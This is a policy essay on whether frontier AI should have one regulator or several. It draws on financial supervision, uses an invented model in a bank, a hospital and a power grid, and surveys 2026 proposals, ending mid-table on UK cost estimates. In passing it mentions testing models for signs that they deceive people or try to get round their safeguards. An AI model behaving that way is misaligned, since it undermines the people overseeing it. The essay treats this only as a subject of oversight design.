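# One regulator or several for frontier AI, and the examiners they would need

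## What regulators, supervisors and examiners do

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, which write software, answer questions about medicine or law and, increasingly, operate other programs with little human direction. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as frontier if it performs no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of capability tests. Governments are now deciding who should oversee the companies that train such models. They could set up one specialised agency, leave the work to the agencies that already oversee banks, medicines, aircraft and power supply, each dealing with AI in its own field, or combine the two approaches. Part of the difficulty is that somebody has to inspect these models and the companies behind them, and few people can do it well.

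Much of the vocabulary comes from banking, where the same argument has run for decades. In 1971 a US presidential commission proposed cutting the number of agencies overseeing banks and similar lenders from five to two, but by 2009 neither that plan nor its successors had become law (Pellerin, Walter and Wescott, *The Consolidation of Financial Market Regulation*, 2009).

### Four jobs under one name

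The word "regulator" covers four jobs: writing the rules, examining firms on site, deciding what to do about the findings, and enforcing that decision if a firm resists. For example, a rule may limit how much a bank can lend to a single borrower. An examiner reads the loan files and finds five loans, each under the limit, to five companies with the same owner. An official must then decide whether the loans break the rule, whether they are dangerous even if they don't, and whether to let them stand or tell the bank to cut back. If the bank refuses, it may face a fine.

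Standard descriptions list fewer jobs. The Group of Thirty, a private body of senior bankers and officials, reviewed 17 jurisdictions in 2008 and distinguished only regulation (issuing rules) from supervision (overseeing firms by applying those rules). The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Bank Regulation* (2018) lists three tools: rules, supervision and enforcement. Both treat the decision as part of supervision, which makes sense in banking because the agency that examines a bank usually also decides what the bank must do. For AI, the decision should be listed separately because the people able to examine a model and the officials with power to act on the findings may well work for different bodies.

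Llewellyn (2006), in *Institutional Structure of Financial Regulation and Supervision*, points out that every country has to perform the same regulatory functions. The disagreement is over which agency should perform each one, and governments can decide this separately for each function. In American consumer protection for banking, for example, one agency writes the rules, but who examines banks and enforces the rules depends on the bank's size. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Financial Services* (2026), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes rules under 19 federal consumer laws, and banks of every size must follow them. The bureau takes the lead in examining only banks with more than $10 billion in assets. The older bank regulators examine smaller banks and enforce the rules there. If the bureau recommends action against a smaller bank,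 the U.S. Code requires that bank's regulator to reply in writing within 60 days, but the regulator decides whether to act.

The dividing line is a political choice. A proposal from the House Financial Services Committee (2026) would raise it to $30 billion, roughly matching the economy's growth since Congress created the bureau. An agency can also have a power and make little use of it. The Congressional Research Service notes that in 2025 the CFPB announced a 50% cut in its supervisory "events", and opened one new public enforcement action in the first 18 months of the Trump administration.

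Even a single organisation may give rule-writing and examination to different parts of itself. In the Federal Reserve System, the Board of Governors writes the regulations and delegates examinations to the regional Reserve Banks, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Supervision & Regulation*.

### Who holds which job

Sector regulators divide the work by industry. Pellerin and her co-authors give the example of an imaginary American company that owns a state-chartered bank and a securities firm. Four agencies oversee the business: the Federal Reserve oversees the parent company, the federal deposit insurer and a state agency oversee the bank, and the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees the securities firm. A loss in the securities firm can endanger the bank, and the bank's regulators may not anticipate it.

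A consolidated regulator holds all of those powers itself. Britain adopted this model in 1997, when it merged its specialist agencies into a single Financial Services Authority and took bank supervision away from the Bank of England, as Llewellyn describes. Britain later abandoned the model. A 2016 survey on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, a Columbia Law School site, lists it as a former example and Germany, Japan and Singapore as current ones.

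The twin peaks model divides regulators by objective instead of by industry. One agency monitors whether firms are sound and the other monitors how they treat customers, and both cover banks, insurers and brokers. The Group of Thirty gave Australia as an example. These labels are imprecise. The Group of Thirty classified Switzerland and Qatar under the consolidated approach in 2008, while the CLS Blue Sky Blog classified both under twin peaks in 2016.

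A central examining body inspects on behalf of several agencies, and each agency keeps its own power to decide. This arrangement is the least familiar and perhaps the most relevant to AI. The Defense Contract Audit Agency has long examined contractors' accounts in this way. It performs all contract auditing for the Defense Department and also serves other parts of government, according to its audit manual (DCAA, 2024). Its auditors mostly advise, and the officials who negotiate and settle the contracts decide what to do with the advice.

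Under a sector approach to AI, the banking agency would oversee AI in banks and the health agency would oversee AI in hospitals. A consolidated regulator would hold the powers over frontier AI developers, and perhaps over some uses of AI. A twin peaks system might make one agency responsible for preventing large-scale disasters and another for ensuring that users are treated fairly. A central examining body would inspect the developers and give its findings to whichever agencies needed them. It could be a government office or an industry-funded one, like the self-regulatory organisations that help police American securities firms.

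### Supervision and examination

Bank officials do more than enforce rules because, according to the Federal Reserve's *About Bank Supervision*, "no set of rules can anticipate every possible risk". Supervision is meant to address the risks that rules miss. Wills divides it into two elements in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*.

Supervision combines a right to information with discretion over how to act on it. Supervisors can read a firm's internal documents, sit in on its meetings and question staff at any level without opening an investigation. They can then offer informal guidance, require a change, delay a product or begin formal proceedings. Without that discretion, they could watch a danger grow but would have to wait until the firm broke a written rule. They also need the right to information, because otherwise they would be basing their orders on the firm's public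 statements.

In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills acknowledges that giving supervisors discretion carries risks. They may decide arbitrarily, or defer to an industry that could later hire them at a much higher salary. Firms may struggle to know what will satisfy them. An agency that holds every developer's secrets is also an attractive target for hackers. Wills still favours supervision for frontier AI developers, but only for problems that no other kind of regulation can handle.

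Supervisors do most of this work through examinations. The San Francisco Fed describes an examination as a review of a bank's activities, finances and handling of risk that ends in a written assessment to the bank. Examiners focus mostly on the areas they think are riskiest. In the American system, as the Congressional Research Service described it in 2018, a bank generally gets a full on-site examination at least once every 12 months. Sound, well-run banks with under $3 billion in assets can go 18 months, and some very large banks have regulators permanently on the premises. Examiners grade each bank from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) on six components, including capital, earnings and management. They can largely check capital against a number, but they have to use their judgment to grade management. A bank that gets a poor grade must fix the problems, though it can appeal.

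An audit has a narrower purpose. Brundage and colleagues define it as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation to give assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets a standard. The auditor may well be a private firm, and its product is an opinion, which it has no power of its own to enforce. An evaluation, in the sense that matters here, is narrower again: a test of what an AI model can do, tends to do, or is prevented from doing. (Brundage and colleagues use the word more widely and include the measurement of organisations.)

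Suppose a developer claims that its model will almost never help anyone write malicious software. Evaluators would try a thousand times to get such help and count the successes. An auditor would check whether the developer's published figure came from the version on sale, and whether its staff ran the test as they described it. An examiner would want to know all of this, and also who saw the results before release, what happened the last time a figure was bad, and whether anybody would have stopped the launch. The developer would have to answer, and could face consequences if an answer was unsatisfactory.

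An examiner therefore needs evaluations, but they are not enough. Brundage and colleagues similarly argue that audits should cover more than the model, because risk also arises from a developer's equipment and decisions, and a model can do harm inside the company without ever reaching a customer. They grade audits on four levels by how much confidence each can give, and they judge the top two not yet feasible. Only at the highest level could an auditor rule out serious deception by the company. A legal right of entry would help an examiner with some of this, but it would not supply the missing technical methods.

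### One model in a bank, a hospital and a power grid

Sector regulators suit products that stay in their sector. An aviation agency can specialize in aircraft, and hospital regulators don't need to understand jet engines. But frontier AI, as Brundage and colleagues observe, is entering many critical sectors at once.

In this invented example, a company trains a model called Tern and sells access to anyone who wants it. A bank, a hospital and a power grid operator each buy access. The checks in the example illustrate the problem and don't follow any country's rules.

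| | Bank | Hospital | Power grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Tern does | Sorts loan applications and drafts letters of refusal | Summarises patients' notes and suggests doses | Reads sensor data and proposes which lines to switch off for repair |
| A serious error | Turns down sound applicants from one district | Overlooks an allergy in a scanned letter | Proposes to switch off two lines that back each other up |
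| What to check on the spot | Refusal rates across groups of applicants; whether the letters give the real reasons | Accuracy on this hospital's own notes; whether a pharmacist reviews each dose | Whether Tern can throw a switch or only propose it; whether staff can run the grid without it |

None of the checks in the bottom row would be possible at Tern's developer, which has never seen the hospital's scanned letters and does not know which power lines back each other up. Other things are the same for all three customers, and an examiner could check them once, at the developer:

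- what Tern can do that would be dangerous in the wrong hands, such as finding ways to break into computer systems;
- how well its safeguards hold up against people who try to get round them;
- how the developer protects the model's weights (the numbers that training produces, in effect the model itself) from theft and tampering;
- whether the published test results describe the version on sale;
- how the developer's own staff use Tern, including versions that it has not released;
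- who in the company can stop a release, and on what grounds.

The bank cannot answer these questions for its regulator because it sees only what Tern sends back. Brundage and colleagues therefore argue that an audit of a company building on a frontier model is fully credible only if someone has audited the model too. They also want checks in each sector and each deployment.

"Once" means once per version. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a system can make an audit's conclusion misleading within days or weeks, and they propose that findings lapse when the assumptions behind them fail. Some questions also belong partly to the developer and partly to the hospital. The developer can measure how often Tern makes up a fact on average, but the hospital needs the figure for its own patients' notes.

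Suppose the developer then issues an update that makes Tern slightly more likely to guess when a number is missing. The bank notices some odd incomes on its loan forms, the hospital catches a wrong dose and the grid operator gets a bad demand forecast. Each regulator hears of one small problem and may reasonably blame the firm it supervises. Someone who heard about all three, or who was examining the developer at the time, would have a much better chance of finding the cause, but might know nothing about drug doses.

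The example also helps with a dispute over whether AI rules should attach to models, their uses or the companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would attach frontier AI rules to large developers. That seems right for the bulleted checks, several of which concern the company more than the model, but it leaves the bottom row of the table to someone else.

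American agencies already divide a simpler problem this way. FedRAMP, the federal programme that certifies cloud computing services, tells an agency to reuse the certification file as evidence about the provider and then test its own set-up, for instance whether its staff can carry out the recovery procedures. Draft rules from May 2026 would bar agencies from adding security requirements to a certified service unless the agency's head or a delegate finds a demonstrable need (FedRAMP, 2026). Reuse is easier for cloud services than it would be for Tern, because a setting that encrypts files does much the same for every customer, whereas a model's errors depend heavily on what people ask of it.

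A sector regulator can sometimes examine the suppliers of the firms it oversees instead. The U.S. Code gives the CFPB authority over companies that provide services to a substantial number of small banks, and requires it to coordinate with the banks' regulators when it examines such a company. If the regulators of the bank, the hospital and the grid all had this power, Tern's developer might be visited by three teams asking about the same safeguards, or by none, because each regulator assumed another had gone.

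Whoever designs the oversight of Tern has to decide whether one agency or several should hold the powers over its developer. They also have to work out what the examiners would need to know and how many it would take. Finally, they have to decide whether the regulators of the bank, the hospital and the grid could rely on a single examination of the developer, while each still decided for itself what to do about Tern.

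## Designs proposed or enacted in 2026

By early December 2026 the federal government had settled none of these questions, despite many proposals. It had twice held back new AI models over the summer, first Anthropic's and then OpenAI's, and technology executives complained that it was making up the rules as it went along. Over the same weeks the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan for regulating frontier AI. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), all three want outsiders to test models before public release and an American-led body that can restrict dangerous ones.

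Three AI company leaders disagree about how much power the government should hold, according to The Next Web's *AI's fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing*. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants a federal agency that can block releases, like the Federal Aviation Administration. Sam Altman of OpenAI prefers an international forum like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which would use access to models and markets as leverage. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wants an industry-funded body under federal oversight, and the US Treasury has backed a similar idea.

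### An industry-funded body under the SEC

Hassabis's model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, industry-funded organisation that oversees American brokerage firms. Its authority comes from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which "essentially farms out oversight" to it, as Eastland and Cook put it in a July report for Bloomberg.

FINRA does all four of a regulator's jobs. It writes rules for its members, inspects them, decides whether they have broken a rule, and fines or expels those that have. Most brokerage firms cannot do business without belonging to FINRA, so expulsion may force a firm to close. If FINRA's examiners find that a broker has traded a pensioner's account repeatedly just to earn commissions, FINRA can fine the firm, and the SEC can review the decision. The SEC can also change FINRA's rules or enforce the law itself, according to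 the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Public members must outnumber industry representatives on FINRA's board, as Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy note in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*.

On 14 July, Hassabis proposed a Standards Body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It would decide which models count as frontier by setting thresholds on a group of benchmarks, which it would keep up to date. It would then test the frontier models for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs that a model deceives people or tries to get round its safeguards. Federal agencies and the national laboratories would help where national security was at stake. Independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers would sit on the board.

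Under Demis Hassabis's proposal for an AI watchdog, developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests were shown to work, every frontier model, domestic or foreign, would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. Models below the frontier would be exempt. Industry would provide most of the money, because Hassabis thinks the watchdog will need world-class staff and substantial computing power. He would also let it coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the dangers became serious enough. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) opens with this power.

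Altman, Elon Musk and Satya Nadella of Microsoft praised the plan. Hassabis hoped to have the body running by the end of the year, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body* (2026). That now looks unlikely, since *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) still listed it among the ideas in circulation on 2 December. The paper also mentions a report that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had privately told President Trump that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea.

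The Treasury's plan became public three days after Hassabis's essay. Eastland and Cook reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop a plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC, and that the White House chief of staff was reviewing it. The plan was meant to satisfy both banks worried about AI-assisted hacking and AI companies tired of unpredictable decisions, and both industries would help to set the standards. Most of the rest was undecided in July, including what tests the regulator would run, who would pay for it and what the SEC would do. The SEC is in some ways an odd agency to oversee it, because the SEC regulates securities markets and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had listed its shares.

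### The dispute over copying FINRA

The simplest objection is that FINRA rests on a body of law and an AI equivalent would not. Ramzanali and Lenhart point out that FINRA enforces statutes that Congress passed as well as standards that the industry developed, and that the SEC has to approve its work. Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, argues in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (2026) that self-regulatory organisations can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. The advocacy group Better Markets, which Ramzanali and Lenhart quote, doubts that FINRA polices brokers adequately even with SEC oversight.

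Hassabis's plan partly answers this objection because it would eventually make the tests a condition of doing business in the United States, which would presumably take a statute. Until that statute passed, a developer that failed the review could still release its model. Hassabis gives no date for the change, saying only that it could follow quickly once the tests work.

Industry funding is the next worry. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy compare it to bond issuers paying the agencies that rate them, an arrangement that damaged public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA's majority of public board members is meant to guard against this, but the three report continuing concern that those members acquire conflicts of interest of their own. Supporters answer that the money has to come from somewhere and that the government has struggled to match what the industry pays. Hassabis makes the first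 of these arguments, and relies on independent experts and secret tests to keep the body honest. The body would begin by designing tests with the developers, then build the capacity to write its own, which the developers would not see in advance and so could not train their models to pass.

Nguyen and her co-authors would instead split the funding by purpose. Industry would pay for shared testing equipment, but only neutral funders could pay for defining "safe" and "tested", so the plan depends on finding such funders. This seems a better safeguard than a board majority, because a developer gains much more from a lenient definition of "safe" than from cheap testing equipment.

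Nguyen and her co-authors also note that an AI examiner, unlike FINRA, might produce national security secrets. It might discover that a model can break into military networks, and foreign spies would want such findings as well as the developers' own secrets. Allied governments might not accept an American industry-funded body as the judge of international standards. Companies now grant outside testers access one release at a time, under non-disclosure agreements, so a body without a guaranteed right of access could examine only what companies chose to show it. Still, Nguyen and her co-authors think a FINRA-like body under the SEC could be reasonable, and they treat these problems as design requirements rather than grounds for delay.

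The Cato Institute objects on constitutional grounds. Congress generally cannot give a private body coercive power and leave it unsupervised. Courts have allowed private bodies to help regulate as long as public officials make the final decisions, and they require closer supervision as the private body's power grows. In *Alpine Securities Corp. v. FINRA*, a federal appeals court concluded at a preliminary stage that FINRA probably could not expel a member through a fast-track process before the SEC had reviewed the case. A private AI regulator that could keep a model off the market might face the same limit, although a court could well treat one blocked release as less drastic than expulsion from an industry.

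Supporters want a private body because it can move quickly, but the approvals and appeals that would make it lawful would also slow it down. Cato thinks FINRA's history shows where this leads. A 1934 law left stock exchanges largely to govern themselves. William O. Douglas, who chaired the SEC later that decade, said the government would "keep the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door". By 1975 Congress was so disappointed with the exchanges' performance that it gave the SEC much more control over their rules and discipline. The shift towards government control continues. CNA's *Wall Street regulator proposes to take control of market surveillance tool* reports that on 20 November the SEC proposed to take direct control of a market surveillance system that an organisation under FINRA's oversight now runs. In that case the complaints were about cost and privacy more than lax policing.

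Cato presents this history as a warning, though it admits that some of the change was justified. The history can also be read more optimistically, because Congress started with a private body that already existed, learned where it failed, and tightened supervision over several decades without having to start again. It is unclear whether AI would allow that much time.

### Private examiners with a government licence

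The leading bill in Congress would have the government license several private firms to examine frontier AI. On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a nearly 270-page draft of the bill, called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would give a permanent legal basis to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department. The Commerce Secretary would appoint CAISI's director, according to the *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from Trahan's office.

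Under the draft, CAISI would license "independent verification organizations" to audit the biggest developers. According to a summary on the legal news site Mondaq, these are developers with annual revenue over $500 million and a model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. The draft would also have barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models.

In July the sponsors turned one part of the draft into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). The bill keeps the private verifiers but puts a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, in charge of licensing them. It also sorts developers by size. According to PolicyRisk, a "large" developer has taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. For a "very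 large" developer, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending.

Under the FRONTIER Act, every frontier developer would have to publish a report on the abilities and risks of each new model. Developers would also report critical safety incidents to the Under Secretary, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Large developers would also report catastrophic risks from models they use only internally. Developers would have 72 hours to report an incident, down from 15 days in the earlier draft, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Only very large developers would have to hire a verifier. The company behind Tern would be one of them if it had taken in $6 billion and spent $12 billion on AI.

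*The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) defines a verifier's assessment as a review of whether the developer's safety framework, governance and risk monitoring are adequate. That would cover who at the company can stop Tern's release, and on what grounds. Hassabis's testers would concentrate instead on what Tern itself can do.

The verifier would make findings but have little power to act on them. Commerce would set the licensing criteria and could intervene directly only when a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*. The federal Attorney General, or a state attorney general who had opted in, would have to pursue any penalties, which could reach $1 million per violation per day.

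The foundation supports the bill because it would use private specialists' existing expertise and let them compete, instead of asking Commerce to build the same capacity from nothing. However, verifiers would be competing for business from the companies they examine. To guard against this conflict of interest, the bill would license only verifiers that are independent of their clients, and would require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on whether verifiers as a group are still independent. An annual report could reveal a pattern of leniency, but probably only after some lenient assessments had already gone through.

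It is also unclear whether Commerce could manage its own part. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticizes the bill for establishing the Under Secretary's office only through a single line in its definitions, although the office's regulations would be due within 180 days. The shortage of examiners would affect Commerce too, because it would need staff who can tell a competent verifier from an incompetent one.

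The bill's future is uncertain. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored it, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that it went to two House committees on 23 July. Democrats won both chambers in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan is now rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. The new version would add disclosures and audits for AI systems that help build their successors.

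The biggest change concerns the states. Section 9(b) of the original would stop them from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's outline of 19 November would let stricter state laws stand (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026), though she has not released the full text. Companies don't want definitions and duties that differ from state to state. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, objects to even a three-year federal ban on state rules, calling three years "a lifetime in AI" (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

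### What the states have enacted

Some of those state laws already exist. New York's RAISE Act, like California's SB 53, requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents to state officials. It relies on what developers report about themselves. Ramzanali and Lenhart note that an Illinois law, SB 315, will go further and require frontier developers to hire independent auditors. The division of work resembles that in the FRONTIER Act, in that the auditor does the examining and the developer has to find and presumably pay the auditor.

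California has started by setting rules for AI auditors. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess the safety of AI models, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). On 18 November, Governor Gavin Newsom published recommendations that would make much more use of auditors. The state would set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment. It could order a developer to shut down a model immediately in an emergency, and could limit the use of AI to design its successors.

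If California enacted all this, it would have a fairly complete regulator, with private examiners, state standards and a power to intervene that few of the federal proposals match. The regulator would cover only one state, but a developer might follow California's rules everywhere to avoid keeping two versions of a model, which would in effect make the rules national. A developer might instead challenge the rules in court.

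Even supporters of regulation disagree about who should pay the examiners. Anthropic privately gave lawmakers a draft bill that would let companies pay the evaluators who check their models. The bill would also override state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting, and set a high bar for blocking a dangerous model. After the draft leaked and many people in AI safety objected, Anthropic promised to rewrite parts of it, according to Ramzanali and Lenhart.

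### A public agency

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama suspects that the United States needs a specialised AI regulator. He writes in Persuasion that when trucks began to carry freight, Congress put them under the Interstate Commerce Commission, which it had designed for railways. He considers this a mistake, because the economics of trucking are very different, and says it explains why aviation later got its own agencies. The same reasoning would count against putting AI developers under the SEC, but it applies less to a bank that uses AI to sort loan applications, because its business is still banking.

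In *The AI Regulatory Commission* (2026), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein sketches a specialised agency, probably with five commissioners. They could investigate companies, write rules, demand regular reports and impose fines, and the courts could review their decisions. They could also issue emergency orders against an imminent or catastrophic threat. Sunstein leaves open whether AI companies should pay for the commission and whether it should license them.

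He would like the commission to be independent of the president but doubts that Congress can still arrange this, given recent Supreme Court decisions. The president could publicly promise not to dismiss commissioners without good cause, but nobody could enforce the promise. The lack of enforceable protection is a weakness in a body that might have to stop a politically connected company from releasing a product. The FRONTIER Act's Under Secretary would face the same political pressure.

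Ramzanali and Lenhart want a broader agency that would oversee safety testing and transparency at AI companies and also handle competition and data protection across the technology industry. They argue that Congress has spent decades passing narrow laws in response to particular scandals. In 1988, for example, it protected the privacy of video rental records after a reporter obtained those of a Supreme Court nominee, but it has never passed a general privacy law for business. They say rules for a handful of AI companies would be another narrow fix, although they accept that such rules may be needed now.

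The case for a single agency covering AI companies, search engines and data brokers is strongest on the problems these businesses share. It is weaker as a plan for the next year or two, because an agency with such a broad remit would take longer to get through Congress, and only a small part of its staff would be able to examine a frontier model. Its remit would also overlap with that of the Federal Trade Commission, which has policed unfair and deceptive practices online since the 1990s.

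In Britain, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights also wants a new public regulator. Its September report, which a law firm summarises on Mondaq, recommends an AI bill that would place duties on developers and on the businesses that use their products. The regulator would be independent, and would investigate companies, enforce codes of practice and punish companies that broke them. High-risk systems would need approval in advance.

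The committee was reacting to Britain's current sector approach. Witnesses described regulators with overlapping roles and too little money, expertise or legal power, so that people harmed by AI often didn't know where to complain. Ofcom, the communications regulator, said discriminatory content online would fall outside its remit unless it was criminal. The government's AI Security Institute tests frontier models but cannot demand access to them. The committee would keep the sector regulators and add a body that could view their work as a whole. A second committee, on business, innovation, science and trade, published *Guardrails for Growth* on 18 November and wants a regulator separate from the institute.

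### The Super Intelligence Force

The Trump administration has not committed to any of the American designs. On 4 October, Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force to recommend how the government should oversee AI, which the administration now calls "super intelligence" in official documents. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former SEC chairman, leads the force. It followed a voluntary accord between Trump and six AI developers in late September. The force has 120 days to report, so its deadline would be the beginning of February 2027 if the count started on the day Trump announced it.

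The force is a committee of officials and outside advisers and has no examiners. According to the Hindustan Times, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission is one of its three vice chairs, and its charter covers risks to banking, energy, transport, farming and the emergency services. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the force will also consult consumers, religious organisations and companies that run critical infrastructure.

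Clayton may let the industry set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026), so a body like FINRA remains possible. He sounded tougher in an October interview that MeriTalk describes, saying that Americans want the government to be "the cop on the beat" and that companies are responsible when their AI systems break into websites. He was considering compulsory incident reports. Compulsory reporting is compatible with a self-regulatory organisation, since FINRA's members also have compulsory duties, but it would need legal authority that the voluntary accord does not provide. Trahan has criticised the force for lacking any authorisation from Congress.

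On 5 November the Justice Department announced its own task force, which will coordinate AI investigations across the department and be its main contact with Clayton's group, according to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*. If other departments do the same, the United States could end up regulating AI by sector without having decided to.

### What sector regulators would keep

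Most of these plans concern frontier developers and include little about the agencies that oversee those developers' customers. An exception is the Cato Institute's alternative, which would replace the single AI FINRA with several private evaluation bodies, each under an existing federal agency. A body for hacking risks might answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and one for biological risks to the Department of Health and Human Services. CAISI would decide which models count as frontier and set a minimum standard of testing. Before a developer could be punished or a model suspended, a federal agency would have to make that decision itself or promptly review the private body's decision.

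Cato hopes that competing evaluators would find better methods, and that an agency familiar with a danger would supervise them better than a new general regulator could. But in the same article it says that existing government institutions are poorly equipped to evaluate these risks, and admits that developers might try to get themselves assigned to the most lenient body. Several of the questions about Tern also don't clearly belong to any one agency under this scheme. The security of its weights and the question of who can stop its release matter to both the hacking experts and the biologists.

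| | Hassabis's Standards Body | FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Sunstein's commission | Cato's specialised bodies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who examines | The body, with federal agencies and national laboratories | Private verifiers with a Commerce licence | The commission | Private evaluators, grouped by type of danger |
| Who decides | The developer at first, later the body | Commerce in an emergency; attorneys general pursue penalties | The commission, subject to the courts | The federal agency above each body |
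| Who pays | Mostly industry | Presumably the developer | Undecided, perhaps AI companies | Not specified |
| Is it compulsory? | Voluntary, then a condition of US deployment | Yes; outside assessment only for the largest developers | Yes for reports; licensing undecided | For Congress to settle |
| Sector regulators' part | Some help with national security tests; nothing on customers' use of AI | State rules for businesses that use AI survive | Not specified | Supervise the evaluators |

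The bottom row has the least detail. The FRONTIER Act at least addresses the states' role. Even its original version leaves them free to regulate the businesses and people who use AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Hassabis and Sunstein seem to assume that banking and hospital regulators will continue as before. Neither explains whether those regulators could see the central body's findings or ask it to investigate something.

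That gap would matter if Tern's update began causing small errors at the bank, the hospital and the power grid. The British human rights committee's proposal comes closest to dealing with it. Its new body would be a single point of contact for people worried about AI harms and would keep a public record of incidents, so reports from all three would at least reach the same place.

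## The theoretical case for one agency and for several

The debate over how many regulators to have long predates AI. Pellerin and colleagues found four recurring aims in the literature on merging financial regulators: saving money through scale, removing overlaps, making it clear who is accountable, and keeping up with companies that run several kinds of business. They also found that countries that merged their agencies still divided authority among more than one body, apparently because they wanted several viewpoints behind decisions with such wide effects. AI adds a shortage of people who can examine a frontier model, and some dangers that no existing agency covers.

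### Scarce specialists and fixed costs

A model-testing team needs specialists, secure computers and access to the model before it can answer any questions, and these costs don't depend on how many agencies use its findings. Few people can do the work. If both points are true, a government gets more from its money and its specialists by paying for one team. The saving is an economy of scale, which Pellerin and colleagues define as using fewer resources per unit of output as an agency grows.

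The Institute for Government's *Artificial intelligence* raises this worry about Britain, whose approach relies on every regulator keeping its own experts and following the technology as models improve. *A Digital Regulator Must Be Empowered to Address AI Issues* (MacCarthy, 2023) describes a remedy proposed by Anton Korinek of the Brookings Institution and others. A separate AI agency with its own powers would oversee general-purpose models and provide technical knowledge to the other agencies.

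An invented example shows when one team is cheaper. Suppose *k* agencies each pay a fixed cost *F* per year for a model-testing team, so that together they pay *kF*. A single team would cost *F*, but each agency would also pay a coordination cost *c* for agreeing on what to test, receiving secret findings securely and working out what they mean for its own field. The total would be *F + kc*. One team is cheaper when

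*F + kc < kF*, or *c < F(k − 1)/k*.

If the regulators of the bank, the hospital and the power grid that use Tern, the invented model from earlier, each run a team costing $12 million a year, the three teams cost $36 million. One shared team saves money as long as coordination costs each agency less than $8 million. The limit is $6 million with two agencies and $10.8 million with ten. It stays below $12 million however many agencies share the team, so sharing cannot save money if coordination costs each agency as much as running its own team.

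The formula makes one shared team look like an easy choice because it assumes that this team would cost no more than a separate one. If serving three agencies took a team twice as expensive, the limit would fall from $8 million to $4 million, and if it took one three times as expensive, sharing would save nothing. The choice therefore depends on how much of the work all three agencies can use. They could all use tests of Tern's safeguards, but not checks on one hospital's notes.

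Measuring the shortage in money also understates it. If each team needs 20 specialists and the government can recruit only 40, even at the highest pay it can afford, it cannot staff three teams.

The best reply is that all this supports having one team of testers, but not necessarily one regulator. Three agencies could share that team and each keep its own powers. Each would still need a few specialists who understood the findings, since without them it may not know what to ask for.

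### What the British government's figures compare

Official estimates from March 2023 seem at first to favour sector regulators on cost. The *UK Artificial Intelligence Regulation Impact Assessment* (2023), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), compared three options with doing nothing, counting costs and benefits over ten years in 2019 prices.

| | Existing regulators, voluntary principles | Existing regulators with a duty to consider the principles, plus central support | New central regulator |
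|---|---|---|---|
| Net value over ten years | −£167.6m | −£351.1m | −£7,510.1m |
| Regulators' extra running costs, 2023 | £4.3m | £12.2m | £34.9m |
| Extra staff | About 37 | About 55, plus 50 at the centre | 300 |
| Businesses' compliance costs over ten years | £107.4m | £201.9m | £6,664.0m |
| New legal duties for businesses | None | None directly | Those in the EU's 2021 draft AI Act |

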